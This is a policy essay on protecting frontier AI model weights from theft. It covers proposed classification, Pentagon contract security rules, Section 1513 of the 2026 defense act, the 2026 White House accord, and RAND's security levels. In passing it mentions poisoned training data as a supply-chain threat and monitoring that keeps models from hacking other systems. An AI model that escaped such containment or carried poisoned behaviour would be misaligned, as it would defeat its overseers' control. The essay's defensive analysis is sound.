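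Aschenbrenner worries about stolen research ideas as well as stolen weights. A stolen model will soon be out of date, but a thief who learns how to train better models can keep using that knowledge. Aschenbrenner also points out that a company falls behind its competitors if it is the only one to adopt expensive security. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that problem, at least within the United States.

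The cryptography findings strengthen his case. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption is valuable to a spy even if the company never publishes them, because the spy could steal the model and use it to find them again. VandeHei notes that the companies "secure and police themselves." It is odd that a government mathematician who discovers such a weakness must lock up a single page of notes, while no comparable rule covers the model that could rediscover it.

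OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies handle research into code-breaking and "who sees what when." But he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, so he was not endorsing classified protection for all frontier training.

The most direct criticism of the NSA's reported plans came from Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also opposes slowing research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay in their statement.

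In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) adds that people can repair only the flaws they know about. He also doubts that the government would make good decisions in secret. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose spare keys government agencies would have held. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Years later the public learned that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys, and the government's standards agency withdrew the standard.

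These are good arguments against hiding mathematics, but they apply less to weights. Another mathematician can find the same weakness by hand or with a different model, but nobody can reproduce a particular set of weights by reasoning alone. A rival who wants an equally good model has to pay for the chips and the training. Keeping weights secret also doesn't usually leave the public exposed to a flaw that someone could have fixed. Soghoian and Castro were discussing encryption research, and someone could agree with everything they said and still want armed guards around a training cluster.

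Their objections do apply to training ideas, which other researchers can rediscover. Classification could also shut foreign staff out of their own work. One of Reuters' sources said this might happen to some non-American cryptographers, and under Aschenbrenner's proposals it could happen across a whole company. He would presumably answer that a country can't protect its most important technology while letting in everyone who is useful. But some of the excluded researchers might then take their knowledge to a foreign competitor, which is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

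Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would see a US government project to build superintelligence as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. They still wanted strong protection for weights, so their objection applies more to a state-run race than to physical security and background checks. But if American developers suddenly moved all their research into guarded facilities, a foreign government might not be able to tell tighter security from a state-run race.

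Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether models were safe. VandeHei, who mostly approves of the NSA's role, compares its informal review of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The public doesn't know which ones or why. Clearances and vaults also don't always keep secrets from getting out. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA, and other attackers used some of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack.

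The balance depends a good deal on how far ahead American developers are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a move to classified facilities that delayed American developers by three months would erase about as much of their lead as a successful theft would. The move could still be worthwhile if it prevented the theft of every later model, but not if the new rules also made each of those models slower to build.

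## Security requirements for weights outside classified programs

Commercial weights are unclassified, but a developer with federal customers still has to follow several sets of security rules. Most of these, like the classified rules, protect the government's information and the computers that hold it. A law passed in December 2025 addresses model weights directly, but the Pentagon does not appear to have turned it into requirements yet.

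### The defense cybersecurity clause

Defense contracts that involve sensitive unclassified information contain a standard clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It defines "adequate security" as protection in proportion to how likely a loss is and how much harm it would do. A Pentagon rule in the Federal Register (2016) limits the duty to provide this security to unclassified systems that a contractor owns or uses and that handle "covered defense information," a term that includes every category of controlled unclassified information. Without that limit, the definition would require a frontier developer to guard its weights extremely well.

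For those systems, contractors follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version that defense contractors use has 110 controls, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Most would be familiar to any security team. Contractors must give people only the access their jobs need, require a second proof of identity at login, encrypt sensitive files, keep logs and prepare for break-ins.

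A developer can meet all 110 requirements without changing anything on the network where it keeps its weights. It sets up separate accounts and computers for the Pentagon work, stores the government's files only there, and blocks connections to everything else. It then assesses those systems and reports the result. If 60 of a company's 5,000 employees work on the contract, the assessment covers their systems and the people who administer them. The reviewer has no reason to ask how many other employees can download the weights.

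Weights could count as controlled information in some cases. *Subpart 204.73*, the part of the defense acquisition rules that goes with the clause, lists data sets, executable code and source code as examples of technical information, and a file of weights is fairly similar. But technical information counts only if it has a military or space application and the government restricts access to it. The federal rule on controlled unclassified information also excludes anything a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was created for one. A general-purpose model that a developer trains for ordinary customers would normally fail both tests. A model that the developer fine-tunes under a Pentagon contract to identify radar signals could pass both, and the developer would then have to keep its weights on systems that meet the 110 controls.

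Contractors often have trouble telling which information counts as controlled. In June 2026 the council that writes the government's acquisition rules proposed a form on which agencies would list the controlled information in each contract. If the proposal takes effect, an official could establish that a government version's weights are controlled by listing them on the form. The proposal would also extend these requirements to contractors for civilian agencies, but would exempt purchases of purely off-the-shelf products.

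Even the existing clause may not bind the frontier developers. Their 2025 Pentagon deals were other transaction agreements, so the clause applies only if the parties included it.

### The suspended certification program

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met the NIST requirements. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check whether they did. A final rule, the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), added the program to defense contracts. Self-assessments began that November. A second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor.

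The Pentagon suspended the second phase on July 13. In a memo quoted by Mayer Brown, Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies cited high costs and a shortage of assessors, and called the program "structurally incompatible" with a rapid expansion of the defense industry. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War then told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from both existing and new contracts, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). Officials were still reviewing contractors' comments in September, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

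For now, contractors assess themselves, and the government checks only some of them. They have good reason to report honestly, because the Justice Department can pursue a company under the False Claims Act for misreporting its compliance. Even the full program would have sent assessors to the same systems that contractors now assess themselves, so it would have given the Pentagon better evidence about the safety of its own files but almost none about the weights.

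### FedRAMP

FedRAMP applies more directly to weights, because its controls help protect the copy inside an approved cloud service. The provider first defines an authorization boundary around the service. An independent assessor then tests the controls inside that boundary, which number more than 400 at the High level, and an agency official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In August 2025, Anthropic's web page for government customers, *Responsible AI that meets government needs*, listed the company's authorizations by service. All the entries were products agencies could buy, such as Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The list included no training clusters or research networks.

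Some FedRAMP controls concern suppliers. A cloud provider that hosts another company's model has to consider whether that company could deliver something harmful, so an assessor might ask how the weights reached the cloud and whether anyone could have altered them on the way. But if someone stole a copy of the weights from the developer's own computers, the government service would keep working normally, and the provider might have no reason to investigate.

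### Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act

Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), headed "Physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for artificial intelligence systems," orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and then make contractors follow it.

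The section covers AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying them. Its definition includes a system's weights, source code, methods, and algorithms, as well as the data used to develop it and the software used to evaluate it. A rule based on this definition could apply inside a training cluster, where the older contractor rules and FedRAMP usually do not apply.

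It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. The words "other agreement" appear to include other transaction agreements. Congress told the Pentagon to write the requirements into its acquisition regulations "or take other similar action." The Pentagon would probably need the second option to cover the frontier developers' existing agreements.

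The threats that the framework must cover include:

- theft or unintended exposure of AI systems or data;
- tampering by an adversary;
- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as counterfeit parts or poisoned training data;
- insider threats in the Pentagon's own workforce.

The last item leaves out the developer's own staff, who are best placed to steal commercial weights. The Pentagon could add them, because the list is not exhaustive and the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

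Congress also told the Pentagon to prioritize the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract the most skilled attackers. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems," a category that includes the government's classified networks. If the Pentagon applied this standard to a developer's own servers, commercial weights could get something close to classified protection without being classified. Nobody would have to decide whether the government owned the weights, and the developer could still sell the model.

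The section's reach depends on what it means for the Pentagon to "acquire" a system. If the Pentagon buys a copy of a model that the developer also sells to the public, the rules could be read broadly to cover the training code and every copy of the weights the developer keeps, or narrowly to cover only the purchased copy. The section's references to development favor the broad reading. But companies would have good arguments for the narrow one, because the section also calls for "narrowly tailored" requirements and tells the Pentagon to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development.

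Even the broad reading leaves gaps. The section would not cover a new model that the Pentagon has not yet acquired, however capable it was. A developer that supplies its model only through a defense contractor, as Anthropic first did through Palantir, may have no agreement of its own with the Pentagon and so may not be covered. Anthropic's exclusion from new Pentagon contracts could eventually leave it outside the section too, although it makes some of the models that a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal.

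Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It only required the Pentagon to send Congress a status update by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published that update, a framework or a proposed rule. Section 1512, which mainly covers the Pentagon's own AI, does set deadlines. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. A report to Congress on current practices and gaps was due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

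Contractors may wait some time for the new framework. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC began as a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and that the Pentagon did not finalize it until autumn 2025. Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to build on its existing frameworks, including CMMC, as far as possible, so the July suspension left the new framework without a settled program to build on.

Recent policy activity has mostly addressed other subjects or proposed weaker measures. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's October 2026 AI procurement memo supported the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate bill that month proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors but only voluntary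 guidance.

### Laws that apply without a government contract

A few binding rules cover developers whether or not they sell to the government. Export controls are the most forceful. In June 2026 the government imposed them on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned to it, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). That security work may have concerned misuse by customers more than theft. Still, the government restricted commercial models without owning or classifying them.

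Export controls mainly limit who may receive something and do not by themselves set rules for how a company guards its servers. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights and also set security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or copying, and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum standard. The European Union's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Both laws address weight theft more directly than any federal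 contract rule in force, but they leave developers a lot of room to decide how much security is enough.

### The August framework

The other federal measures of 2026 are voluntary. In early August the White House discussed a framework for evaluating new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling," according to Fortune. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc," while the companies suggested ideas that would keep federal contracts coming.

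One reported part of the framework is relevant to theft. During a 30-day review, submitted models are to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) took this to mean that a developer might have to restrict its staff's use of its newest model while the government evaluated it.

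The reported protection would be stricter than anything in the ordinary contractor rules, because it could reduce the number of people inside the company who can copy the weights. Its timing would also help, because the developer would not yet have put copies of the model on thousands of commercial servers. But a developer can decline to submit a model, and the protection lasts only as long as the review. It would also do little good if the developer kept other copies of the weights in less secure places.

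### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. It describes four layers of control:

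1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

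Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) included the phrase "police yourselves."

The accord originally had no dates, but the administration and the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

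*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes passages from the four layers, none of which mentions weights or theft. The passages mention cybersecurity only as one of the areas in which companies should monitor their models' abilities. The auditors assess the controls set up under the first layer, so they could give a company a good report without testing whether an outsider could copy its weights.

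The companies could still cover theft in the minimum standards due in January. Some of the measures that keep a model contained would also help prevent theft. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the accord, and both hold copies of other companies' models in their clouds.

Earlier voluntary promises were more explicit about weights. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other companies told the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights." They made much the same promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and xAI joined them. Neither promise specified a level of protection or provided for an outside check. The 2026 accord adds an outside auditor but seems to omit model weights.

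### Company commitments and RAND's security levels

With so few binding requirements, the protection of commercial weights depends mostly on each developer's choices. The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and breaking into buildings, and defines five security levels by the kind of attack each should be able to stop. The budgets and times below are rough guides.

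| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal groups, and theft by insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Up to $10 million and about a year |
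| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion and several years |

RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024. Reaching it would take years, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. They would also need isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that could run a model without ever releasing the weights.

RAND also recommended strict physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work because the weights are so large. If a research network can send out no more than 10 megabits a second, stealing a two-terabyte model takes about 18.5 days even if the thief uses the whole connection, which gives security staff time to notice. Commercial servers send out too much text for a limit that low.

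All four main developers published policies on weight security in 2025, though they described their goals in different ways.

- **Anthropic** put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard includes limits on outgoing data and requires two people to approve access to weights. It is meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state's resources. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company.
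- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended about SL2 for models that give substantial help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.
- **OpenAI** listed the kinds of security controls that it would require for models with "High" capability in its Preparedness Framework, but did not tie them to RAND's levels.
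- **xAI** said in its risk management framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information.

Companies revise these policies often, and newer versions may promise more or less. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND in giving SL5 as an example of a goal that a company could not reach alone. The example is fair, but it is a weaker reason for stopping at SL3, because RAND did not consider SL4 out of reach in the same way.

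Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a developer meets its own target. California can penalize a large developer for breaking its published framework, so these policies are no longer purely voluntary. However, the developer still writes the framework and can change it. An auditor hired under the White House accord could test weight security if the company asked.

Neither Anthropic's standard nor xAI's stated level of protection extends to attacks by a determined state; both are roughly at SL3 or below. RAND assumed that an SL5 attacker would have a thousand times the budget of an SL3 attacker.
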